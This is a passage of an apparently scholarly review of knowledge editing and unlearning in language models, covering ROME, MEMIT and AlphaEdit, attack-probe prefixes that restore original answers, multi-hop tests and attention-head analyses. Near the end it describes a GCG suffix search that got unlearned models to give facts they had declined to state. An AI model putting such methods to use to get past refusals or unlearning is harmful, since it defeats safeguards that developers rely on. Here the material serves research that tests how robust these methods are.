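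ROME edits GPT-2 XL at a layer well below these heads and doesn't change their weights. A head may still write "Seattle" if it responds to the subject's identity, which the edit is designed to preserve, but it may not if it needs the attributes that the MLPs added. Geva and colleagues tested how much the heads depend on this enrichment by giving them subject vectors from early layers, before most of it had happened. The heads then extracted the right attribute up to 50% less often, so enrichment matters a lot, but many extractions didn't require all of it.

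The same experiments suggest that the last subject position isn't the only source. When Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's last position from attending to the last subject position, attention layers still extracted the answer for 37.7% of prompts, compared with 68.2% normally. Some of that information had probably passed through the words after the subject, which can attend to its name. After an edit, those words would receive the edited vector too. An earlier token in the name, such as "Space", comes before the position the edit targets, so a head that attends to it will receive an almost unchanged vector unless that token's own key has a large share of the edit.

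There is no mathematical reason for facts to be confined to MLPs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a single matrix. Give every input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and every answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$, and write $f(x)$ for the right answer to $x$. The matrix

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^T$$

then stores all the pairs at once, because multiplying it by one of the inputs gives

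$$We_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the right answer and the second is interference from the other pairs. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so their dot products are small. The right answer therefore still has the highest score, provided there aren't too many pairs. A $d \times d$ matrix can hold roughly $d^2$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

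This argument applies whether the matrix belongs to an MLP or to an attention head. Nichani and colleagues proved that a transformer with one attention layer can answer every question in an artificial recall task, in which a subject and a relation are hidden among irrelevant tokens. It can store the facts in either its attention value matrices or an MLP, as long as the number of parameters there is roughly proportional to the number of facts. The proof shows what weights can do, but not where training puts the facts in a model with dozens of layers.

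Still, a transformer won't necessarily store facts in its MLP, even when researchers want it to. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) uses a test designed to tell whether a small transformer looks facts up in its MLP or has memorised them in its attention weights. Four changes to the architecture were enough to get over 99% accuracy on this test. One of them froze the attention layer's value and output matrices so that they passed vectors on unchanged and couldn't store facts.

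### Conflicting evidence from Qwen

Qwen models are the best candidates for large models that keep facts in attention, but the evidence depends on the test. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, restoring the output of early attention layers had a large effect on Qwen's answers. A second test restored the subject's vector but kept one component in its noisy state. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the most important attention layer noisy reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 31% for attention and 70% for the MLP, so by this test attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2.

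The paper gives more weight to a third test, which zeroed five consecutive layers and again found that early attention mattered in Qwen. It argues that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. That is plausible, but the third test counts how many of the model's top 50 words are related to the subject, and a model could lose many of those and still give the right answer. Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in this test, so the results don't divide cleanly by model family. Park and Jo found that early MLPs were the main site in Qwen2.5-7B and that attention contributed less.

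The early attention effects may also have a more mundane explanation. A name like "Space Needle" is several tokens long, and attention has to combine them before the model can identify the subject. Restoring those layers might therefore recover the name rather than a fact about it.

In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat tracing effects as evidence of storage. They traced Qwen2.5-7B, found that attention had its strongest influence in roughly the first five layers, and argued that editing only MLPs can leave outdated knowledge behind. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, also changes attention output matrices, and divides the update between MLP and attention layers according to their traced contributions. They report that its edits succeed more often and generalise better than those of MLP-only methods. But an edit can succeed at a layer that didn't hold the fact,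 so these gains don't show that the attention layers held the old answers.

### Many contributions to one answer

The most direct evidence that several components produce a single answer comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using direct logit attribution. This method applies the logit lens to a single component's output to see how much it adds to each token's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. They also split each head's contribution among the tokens it came from.

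They found four kinds of contribution. Subject heads extract attributes of the subject whatever the question is. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted "basketball". Relation heads depend on the question and promote many possible answers, such as various countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs mostly promote answers of the right type. Each contribution by itself is often too weak or unspecific to produce the right answer, but they all raise its score, so it ranks highest when they are added up.

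An edit would affect these contributions differently. A relation head that promotes cities in general would promote both "Seattle" and "Paris", before and after the edit. A subject head is a better candidate for preserving the original answer, if it can still get "Seattle" from the edited vector. Chughtai and colleagues didn't edit the model, so they identified possible routes but didn't show that any of them survives an edit.

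Components can also change their contribution when another one fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at the last position with its output from an unrelated prompt, then measured how the later layers responded. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

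Self-repair is an example of the redundancy that Barez and colleagues warn about in removal experiments. McGrath and colleagues' results show redundancy in how the model extracts a fact, but they don't establish that it stores a second copy. The experiments changed only the last position, so the subject's vector remained intact and later heads could have extracted the answer from it.

This experiment doesn't show whether an edit triggers self-repair. An edit removes the signal for "Seattle" and also adds a strong one for "Paris", and McGrath and colleagues did not establish what the compensating heads respond to.

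### Three routes back to the original answer

Suppose that a head in an edited model adds "Seattle" to the last position. It could be doing so in one of three ways:

- It reads "Seattle" from what unedited layers wrote at the subject.
- It applies a mapping from the Space Needle to Seattle in its own weights.
- It copies "Seattle" from somewhere else in the prompt.

Reading and mapping both show that the model still holds the fact in parameters the edit didn't change. Copying doesn't show this, because the head takes the answer from the prompt, as with the question that named Biden. Testing with a prompt that doesn't contain the answer rules out copying. Direct logit attribution alone can't distinguish the three, because a head's contribution to "Seattle" can be equally large whichever way the head produced it.

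It is harder to separate reading from mapping. Even when the information comes from MLPs, the head's weights do a good deal of the work, because the right attribute ranks low on average in the subject's vector before extraction. Replacing the subject's vector with one from before the MLPs enriched it would help. A head that still promoted "Seattle" would probably be relying on its own weights. (Researchers have found heads that promote the original answer in edited models, and the same question arises about them.)

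An edit could override such a head on most prompts but not on a few. As a simple example, suppose the MLPs and the heads each add a fixed amount to the logits of "Seattle" and "Paris".

| Situation | MLP route | Heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | +4 to Seattle | +2 to Seattle | Seattle leads by 6 |
| After the edit | +7 to Paris | +2 to Seattle | Paris leads by 5 |
| After the edit, with a prompt that weakens it | +1 to Paris | +2 to Seattle | Seattle leads by 1 |

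If these were the only two possible answers, a lead of 5 would give "Paris" a probability of 99.3%. The edit would look almost perfect, even though the heads contribute the same amount as before. With the weakening prompt, "Seattle" would get 73%.

The last row assumes that the weakened MLP route gives nothing back to "Seattle", which is unlikely for a ROME edit. Take a prompt whose key has a share $a$ of the edit, and for which the old matrix would still have added 4 to "Seattle". The edited matrix adds $7a$ to "Paris" and $4(1-a)$ to "Seattle". With the heads' 2 included, "Seattle" wins when

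$$4(1-a) + 2 > 7a$$

or when $a$ is below about 0.55. Without the heads, it would still win when $a$ is below about 0.36. So a prompt that brings back "Seattle" isn't enough to show that attention heads preserved it, because the edited matrix could have produced it alone.

To find out, a researcher would have to remove the heads' contribution and check whether "Paris" again has a higher logit than "Seattle". Self-repair could obscure the result. If later components made up for 70% of the loss, as they did in the Chinchilla model, removing heads that contribute 2 would lower the logit of "Seattle" by only 0.6, and in the last row of the table it would still be higher than that of "Paris".

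## Questions on which edited models return to the old answer

CounterFact tests an edit by asking for the edited fact in a few different wordings. Researchers have since asked edited models many other questions, and the models often return to the original answer. Only some of these questions mention the original answer, and this greatly affects what a return to it can show.

### Prefixes that name the original answer

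Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the ordinary prompt but goes back to the original when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of text:

- a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, at most three sentences long (for the Space Needle edit, a short description of Seattle)
- the original answer repeated several times
- a question that names the whole original fact, like the one about Joe Biden

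An attack probe is one of these prefixes $a$ followed by the ordinary prompt $x$. Two measures score the edited model $f'$ on the probes:

$$\text{OM} = \text{share of probes with } f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

$$\text{OP} = \text{share of probes with } P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two texts. If a third word beats both answers, the probe can count towards OP but not towards OM.

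Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and six of them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The seven were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, r-ROME (the version of ROME that uses the same key throughout), PMET (a relative of MEMIT), MEND (which trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits) and ordinary fine-tuning. These are the results in percent for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on CF-a, a test set they made from CounterFact. The efficacy figures are for the Wikipedia group.

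| Method | Efficacy | OM, Wikipedia | OP, Wikipedia | OM, repetition | OM, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 33.7 |

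After AlphaEdit edits, the model preferred the new answer on every ordinary prompt but gave the original answer to nearly three quarters of the probes that began with a Wikipedia summary.

The rankings of methods and prefixes vary by model. With the Wikipedia prefix, MEMIT's OM was 34.5% on the smaller Qwen model and 74.2% on the larger one. The question prefix was among the less effective on LLaMA but the most effective against ROME on both Qwen models (64.2% and 68.5%).

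On ZsRE-a, which comes from the question-answering dataset ZsRE, the Wikipedia prefix on LLaMA produced a lower OM than on CF-a for most methods, at 43.7% for AlphaEdit and 33.8% for ROME. On the larger Qwen model, AlphaEdit had an OM of 27.3% and an OP of 90.9%, so the original answer nearly always outscored the new one, but the model usually output something else. A prefix can evidently weaken an edit without bringing back the original answer, although this group seems to contain only 22 probes.

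### How the test cases were chosen

Xie and colleagues built the test sets from facts that the unedited model completed correctly. They edited these facts with ROME, tried the attack probes, and kept only the cases in which the model went back to the original answer. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, which left 1,011 cases in CF-a and 469 in ZsRE-a. Because they selected the cases this way, the 72.5% figure for AlphaEdit does not mean that 72.5% of its edits are superficial.

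Every case in the pool had therefore reverted under at least one of those three methods. The OM figures are rates among susceptible cases, so the rates among all edits must be lower, possibly much lower.

The selection also makes it hard to compare ROME, MEMIT and MEND, because a method that contributed more cases to the pool will tend to score worse on it. AlphaEdit and PMET were not used in the selection. Their high rates mean either that facts which revert under one method tend to revert under others, or that these two methods often revert on facts in general.

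The groups are also small. The efficacy figures for LLaMA imply that its Wikipedia group contains 59 edits, and the OM figures are consistent with 91 probes. ROME and MEMIT differ by two probes in the OM column.

Even with a representative sample, an edited model could copy the original answer from the prefix, since all three prefixes contain it. Questions that lead to the answer without mentioning it avoid this problem.

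### Questions that take several steps

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. When asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, the edited model still answers "Madrid". The question contains neither "Spain" nor "Madrid", so the model must have got the answer from its parameters.

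The usual test of this kind is MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark. Its most used version has 3,000 questions that each chain two to four facts, and an editor changes one to four of the facts in each chain. A successor, *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025), has 11,924 questions and adds facts with several correct answers, as well as edits that add or delete some of those answers. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that unedited GPT-J gave the original answer to 43.4% of the MQuAKE questions. After editing, the model gave the correct new answer to 7.6% with ROME and 8.1% with MEMIT.

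Those scores show that edited models fail, but they don't distinguish a return to the original answer from an unrelated wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues counted how often GPT-J gave the original answer before and after editing with PMET, and grouped the questions by where the edited fact comes in the chain. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Place of the edited fact | Original answer, before | Original answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
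|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1,824 questions) | 38.4 | 23.6 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Middle (390) | 35.9 | 35.7 | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| Later (786) | 44.3 | 41.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The edit removed over a third of the original answers when the edited fact came first, but had almost no effect when that fact came later, as in the Picasso question.

The update formulas suggest why. A question that doesn't contain the word "Spain" probably has no token whose key has a large share $a(k)$ of the edit, so it hardly activates the edit.

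### Later layers as the source

Some part of the model must still connect Spain with Madrid, or Picasso with Madrid directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the connection is in later MLP layers, which the edit doesn't touch. Using the logit lens on two-step questions in unedited GPT-J, they found that the intermediate entity ("Spain") was most visible at the last position in layers 15 to 17, while the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the entity, the entity had no such peak before the answer appeared.

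If this timing is right, the early MLPs that these editors change can't turn "Spain" into "Madrid", because they have already run at the last position by the time "Spain" appears there.

To test whether the model uses the intermediate entity, they altered the vector at the last position so that the logit lens no longer showed it. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 lowered the answer's final probability, but doing it with an unrelated word did not. They then altered the MLP outputs in the same way and found an effect in layers 17 to 21. This second result is weaker evidence because they measured the answer's probability in the same MLP output they had altered. "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have similar vectors in the output matrix, so removing one could lower the other's probability even if the MLP had retrieved nothing.

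Their editing method, IFMET, makes an ordinary edit in the early layers and then uses a two-step prompt to make a second edit in deeper layers. On questions where the edited fact came later, new answers rose from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4% with IFMET, and original answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3%. Both the deeper layers and the two-step prompt were necessary. On a subset of MQuAKE, PMET alone got 15.9% of new answers right and IFMET got 28.4%. Making the second edit in deeper layers with one-step prompts reached only 17.7%, and making it in the early layers with two-step prompts reached 15.1%.

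Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact, so IFMET's success doesn't prove that the deeper layers stored "Madrid". It does show that later layers can still override much of an edit made in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues also built their two-step prompts from MQuAKE's own facts, which may have made the test easier. *ACE* (2025) adds that IFMET didn't explain why deeper edits help.

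Results with ROME depend on layer depth in a similar way. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* edited a single layer of GPT-J and tested the model on two-step questions. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy was 28.3% for edits at layer 5 and 3.3% for edits at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy rose from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20, even though edits in higher layers generalise worse.

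Fine-tuning shows the opposite pattern. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes teaching three models new facts by training small add-on matrices in all their attention and MLP layers. The fine-tuned models answered 81–89% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the last step, but only about 30% when another step followed. In one example of the latter, the model is taught that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of her country of citizenship.

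Shi checked which country the second step was using by looking at the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the country. In layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, this vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the edit. Replacing it with the vector the unedited model produces for the new country's name raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The fine-tuned model could state the new country, but in most questions the layers that use the country to work out the answer still received a vector closer to the old one.

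In both cases, the old answer seems to return through the part of the computation that the edit doesn't reach. PMET changes what the model retrieves from a named subject but misses the lookup in later layers, while fine-tuning changes the model's final output without changing the intermediate result.

### Other ways to get the old answer

Even when copying is ruled out, the model may have memorised the answer to the whole question rather than used the original fact. Markowitz and colleagues describe a model that contains the edited fact that Rishi Sunak is the British Prime Minister, and the fact that Sunak is married to Akshata Murty, but still names Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's spouse. News articles would have connected "the Prime Minister's wife" with Carrie Johnson many times, so the model doesn't have to recall Boris Johnson to give her name. An edit could therefore completely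 overwrite the fact about the Prime Minister without changing this association.

K-Edit also edits such links, which raised GPT-J's MQuAKE score from 8.1% to 14.5%. About half of the gain remained when Markowitz and colleagues left out the links that the questions tested. Shortcuts therefore can't explain everything, but they make it hard to say how much of the return to old answers comes from the original fact.

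The best test would be to disable the later MLPs in an edited model and see whether the original answer disappears, using questions for which a memorised shortcut is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues intervened on the unedited model.

Multi-step failures can also come from an edit that is too strong. In the ROME experiments on GPT-J, the edited model often gave the new first-step answer when the question asked for the second step. Removing that answer from the candidates raised correct responses from 85 to 121 for edits at layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 in the unedited model. Shi found something similar after fine-tuning. In 25–56% of the errors, the model gave the new intermediate answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. The failures behind a low MQuAKE score thus include both returns to the old fact and overuse of the new one.

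*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* also found the original answer among the edited model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases, and suggests that the edit overrides the old association without erasing it. This is weak evidence, since a plausible answer of the right type could rank in the top ten even if the model stored no link between it and the subject.

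### Reversed questions

Edited models show the largest failures on reversed questions, but these failures are the least informative about the original fact. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) change a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", then ask for the capital of England. After AlphaEdit edits to LLaMA-3 8B, the model recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse.

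The old answer to the reversed question is London, which belongs to a different fact. The edit didn't target the association from England to London, so we can't infer from that association's survival whether "Paris is the capital of" can still lead to France.

Asking the edited model for the capital of France would test the original fact in reverse, but as with the Space Needle and Seattle, the answer may come from a separate association in the other direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training objectives that improve recall in reverse. Even when these worked, the internal vectors were consistent with the model storing the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that an edit fitted to one key may not activate when the question is asked in the other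 direction.

### Implied facts

An edit to one fact usually has consequences for others. If Lionel Messi changes teams, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences. Four of its six tests check that related answers change: logical implications, two kinds of two-step question, and questions that use another name for the subject. The other two check that the edit does not change certain other facts. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original facts the model knew.

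Edited models were at least 86.8% accurate in every setting when questions used another name for the subject. They were less accurate on questions about the logical implications of an edit, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which tend to have more facts connected to them.

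Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. When edits made with ROME failed, GPT-2 gave the original answer 27% of the time, GPT-NeoX 24% and LLaMA 20.5%. Otherwise the models gave a non-answer such as "unknown", or something wrong or irrelevant. So most failures on implied facts are not returns to the old answer.

The same analysis included a method that leaves the weights unchanged and only puts the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". The original facts were certainly still in the model, yet it gave the original answer in only 32%, 10% and 11% of the failures. A model can evidently keep a fact and still seldom give it as the answer when it gets an implied question wrong, so ROME's results don't establish that it had overwritten the original facts.

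*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests whether the original fact can be deduced from an edited model's other answers. The researchers used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edited model answered a direct question about his school with Ilvermorny, but its other answers still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. After the edit, 80 of 100 such chains of questions still led from Harry Potter to Hogwarts.

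They measure this with Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR). For a chain of $n_i$ questions, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the original answer at each step, and $R'_i$ the same product after the edit. Then

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

A score of 1 means the chains work as well as before the edit, and the square roots give shorter chains more weight. The Harry Potter edit scored 0.78 overall and 0.2 on the single direct question, so the model still answered that question with "Hogwarts" a fifth as often as before.

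The longer chains aren't evidence that the edited association survived. Each link is a separate fact that the edit wasn't meant to change, so a user could reach Hogwarts through these links even if nothing in the model connected Harry to the school directly. That still matters a lot to anyone who wants to hide a fact.

A low IFR also isn't evidence that an edit removed the original fact. Over the full set of 1,406 chains, Llama 3 8B had an IFR of 0.51 with AlphaEdit and 0.13 with ROME. But AlphaEdit also preserved related facts better, scoring 0.89 on that measure to ROME's 0.69. A chain fails if any link does, so ROME may have made the original fact harder to deduce by damaging the facts around it.

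## Attention heads that carry the original answer

A prompt that brings back "Seattle" shows that an edit has failed, but not which part of the model produced the word. Xie and colleagues looked for that part by using ROME and MEMIT to edit the three models they had tested with attack probes. They conclude that certain attention heads in the later layers contain the original knowledge. Their experiments are good evidence that these heads help bring the original answer back. It is much less clear that the heads recall the answer, because every prefix in the test set names or describes it, and the heads could be copying it from there.

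### Patching vectors from one prompt into another

Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the ordinary prompt and on the attack probe. They then repeated the ordinary run, replacing one residual stream vector with the vector for the same token and layer from the probe run. If this changes the prediction, the prefix's effect on that vector matters for the answer.

At the last subject position, replacing the vector had an effect mainly in the early layers, where it made the new answer less probable, but still more probable than the original. At the last position, the effect came in the later layers, and the original answer became more probable than the new one. The paper calls this the "Reversal of the Residual Stream".

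Part of this reversal is guaranteed. The model computes its prediction from the final layer's vector at the last position, so replacing that vector with the probe's reproduces the probe's prediction exactly, including the original answer if the probe brings it back. The depth at which the change appears is more informative. The original answer seems to reach the last position mostly in the later layers, which is also where Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extract attributes in unedited models.

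### A weaker new answer at the subject

The prefix could have its early effect by adding information about the original answer to the subject's vector, or by weakening the new answer there. To find out which, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject position at every layer and calculated an inhibition score,

$$\text{IS}^{(l)}(o^*) = -\log P_{\text{LL}}\big(o^* \mid h^{(l)}\big)$$

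where $P_{\text{LL}}$ is the probability that the logit lens gives a word. A higher score means that the new answer is less visible. In LLaMA3-8B, the prefix raised the score in roughly layers 5 to 15. With the prefix present, the original answer also ranked below the new one throughout the early layers. They infer that the prefix hinders the build-up of the new answer and that hardly any of the original accumulates at the subject.

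If the prefix lowers the key's share $a(k)$, the first of these effects would follow from the formula for the edit write. But the inhibition score doesn't measure that share, so this explanation is only plausible.

The claim about the original answer is weaker. Attention heads in unedited GPT-2 extract attributes that rank low at the subject, so a low rank doesn't mean the heads have nothing to extract. The ranks also come only from runs with the prefix, not the ordinary prompt, so we can't tell whether the prefix made the original answer rank higher or lower.

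### Late attention layers

To find what adds the original answer at the last position, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the input and output of every MLP and of each attention layer's output matrix, which turns the heads' results into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. The original answer was always less probable in an MLP's output than in its input. But in some late attention layers, such as layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, it was much more probable in the matrix's output than in its input.

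These comparisons between inputs and outputs are rough. An MLP's input contains everything that earlier layers have written, so an MLP can strengthen the original answer even if its own output shows a lower probability for that answer than its input does. The input to an attention output matrix isn't yet in the residual stream's coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the logit lens to decode it correctly. Some late attention outputs do decode to the original answer, which is informative regardless of what the inputs show.

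A better test was to zero the output of the suspect attention layers during the probe run, then patch the resulting last-position vectors into the ordinary run as before. The original answer no longer overtook the new one. This is causal evidence that the reversal depends on those layers, although zeroing a layer removes the output of all its heads.

### Removing individual heads

To narrow this down, Xie and colleagues gave each head a score that they call LOPH, for "latent original probability of each head":

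$$\text{LOPH} = P_{\text{LL}}\big(o \mid W_O^{(l,h)} x^{(l,h)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(l,h)}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ has gathered from the tokens it attends to, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is that head's part of the output matrix. The score is the probability the original answer would get if the head's output were the only vector in the residual stream. Xie and colleagues zeroed every head with a score above 0.1 and ran the attack probes again. They describe the threshold as a compromise, since a higher one could miss important heads and a lower one could include irrelevant ones.

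These are the average probabilities of the two answers, in percent, with all heads working and with the selected heads zeroed.

| Model | Edit | Original, all heads | Original, heads zeroed | New, all heads | New, heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
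| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The original answer lost 16 to 25 percentage points but still led in every row, so these heads are only part of the cause. Later components may have made up for some of the loss, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed. If so, the heads matter more than the table shows.

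When these heads were removed, much of the probability that the original answer lost didn't go to the new answer. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the original answer lost 21.6 points and the new one gained only 4.2. The new answer gained more than half of what the original lost only in Qwen2.5-7B after MEMIT edits. If the heads had only been masking an intact edit, removing them should have restored more of the new answer. The small gains make more sense if the prefix had also weakened the new answer at the subject.

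The number of heads that matter seems to vary by model. Raising the threshold to 0.3, which leaves more heads working, hardly changed the result for LLaMA3-8B with ROME, where the original answer still lost 19.6 points. In Qwen2.5-14B with ROME, the loss shrank from 15.7 points to 5.6, so the original answer there must also depend on many weaker heads.

The method selects heads because their outputs favour the original answer, so removing them should make that answer less likely almost by construction. The experiment needs a baseline that zeroes the same number of random late heads, to show how much of the effect comes from general damage. It would also help to select the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) did this in a related experiment, choosing heads on a small sample of questions about capital cities and measuring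 their effect on the rest. Xie and colleagues describe neither a random baseline nor such a split.

### The directions in which a head writes

Xie and colleagues then took the output matrices of these heads apart with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_O^{(l,h)} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Each $u_i$, called a left singular vector, is a fixed direction in the residual stream. Multiplying the matrix by the head's input $x$ gives

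$$W_O^{(l,h)}x = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i v_i^T x$$

so everything the head writes is a mixture of these directions, in amounts $\lambda_i$ that depend on the input. A head in LLaMA3-8B has 128 of them.

They removed one direction at a time from a head's output, measured how far the original answer's logit-lens probability fell, and kept the 5% or 10% of directions with the largest effect. For a LLaMA3-8B head, that is about 6 or 13 directions. They then decoded the head's output using only those directions and checked whether each answer was among the top words. The share of cases in which it was is the decoding success rate. For LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, with 5% of the directions and the top five words, the rates in percent were:

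| Head | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, head 20 | 64.4 | 4.6 |
| Layer 31, head 6 | 62.9 | 2.3 |
| Layer 31, head 7 | 62.9 | 2.3 |
| Layer 24, head 3 | 50.8 | 6.1 |
| Layer 30, head 29 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Layer 23, head 27 | 6.1 | 0.0 |

The gap is large, but again the method almost guarantees a gap, because it keeps the directions that contribute most to the original answer. A fair comparison would select directions for the new answer in the same way and measure how often they decode to that answer.

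Removing the selected directions while the model ran on the attack probes had less effect than removing whole heads. These are the average probabilities in percent. The starting values differ from those in the table of zeroed heads, so the two experiments probably used different sets of cases.

| Model | Edit | Original: intact | −5% | −10% | New: intact | −5% | −10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
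| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 61.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 57.4 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 64.3 | 55.9 | 51.1 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 66.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 62.9 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 62.0 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 | 21.8 |

The original answer still had a probability of 43.4% in LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, compared with 25.1% for the new answer, even with 20% of the directions removed.

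Xie and colleagues interpret the singular vectors as encoding the original knowledge. I think this reading is too strong for a decomposition like this, or at least needs another step to support it.

The head writes every answer, whether "Toronto", "Apple" or "Microsoft", as a combination of the same 128 fixed directions. The amounts $\lambda_i$ of each direction determine the output on a particular prompt, and they depend on what the head has gathered from other tokens. The decomposition therefore shows how a head writes an answer but not where the answer came from, since a head that copied "Toronto" from the prompt could write it in the same directions.

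Many of the same heads also appear after both ROME and MEMIT edits. In LLaMA3-8B, all five heads analyzed for MEMIT are among the six listed for ROME, and in Qwen2.5-14B the two methods share eight heads out of ten. Heads that bring back many different facts, whichever method made the edit, seem more likely to move answers in general than to store particular facts. This isn't conclusive, since Geva and colleagues found single heads whose weights held hundreds of mappings.

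### Models trained to forget

Xie and colleagues extended the analysis to unlearning, which aims to remove a fact from the model without replacing it. They took the first 50 targets from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge, and trained a separate copy of LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct on each one with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the target text less likely. They kept the questions the trained model declined to answer. For each of these, they used an automated search called GCG to find a suffix that made the model give the original answer. This left 50 samples covering 26 targets.

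Some late heads again promoted the original answer, but much more weakly. The highest average score was only about 0.08, so Xie and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02. They scored only the first token of multi-token answers. Removing the top 5% of singular vectors in the selected heads reduced the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% reduced it to 29.0%.

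These drops are larger than those in the edited models, possibly because the lower threshold included more heads. They are uncertain evidence about memory, because GCG searches for whatever tokens make the answer more likely, and nothing in the procedure as described prevents it from putting the answer, or pieces of it, into the suffix. The models had also declined to answer, so the suffix may mainly have overcome a refusal. In that case the fact was probably still in the model, but we learn little from the experiment about how an edit that installs a competing answer works.

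### Copying as a rival explanation

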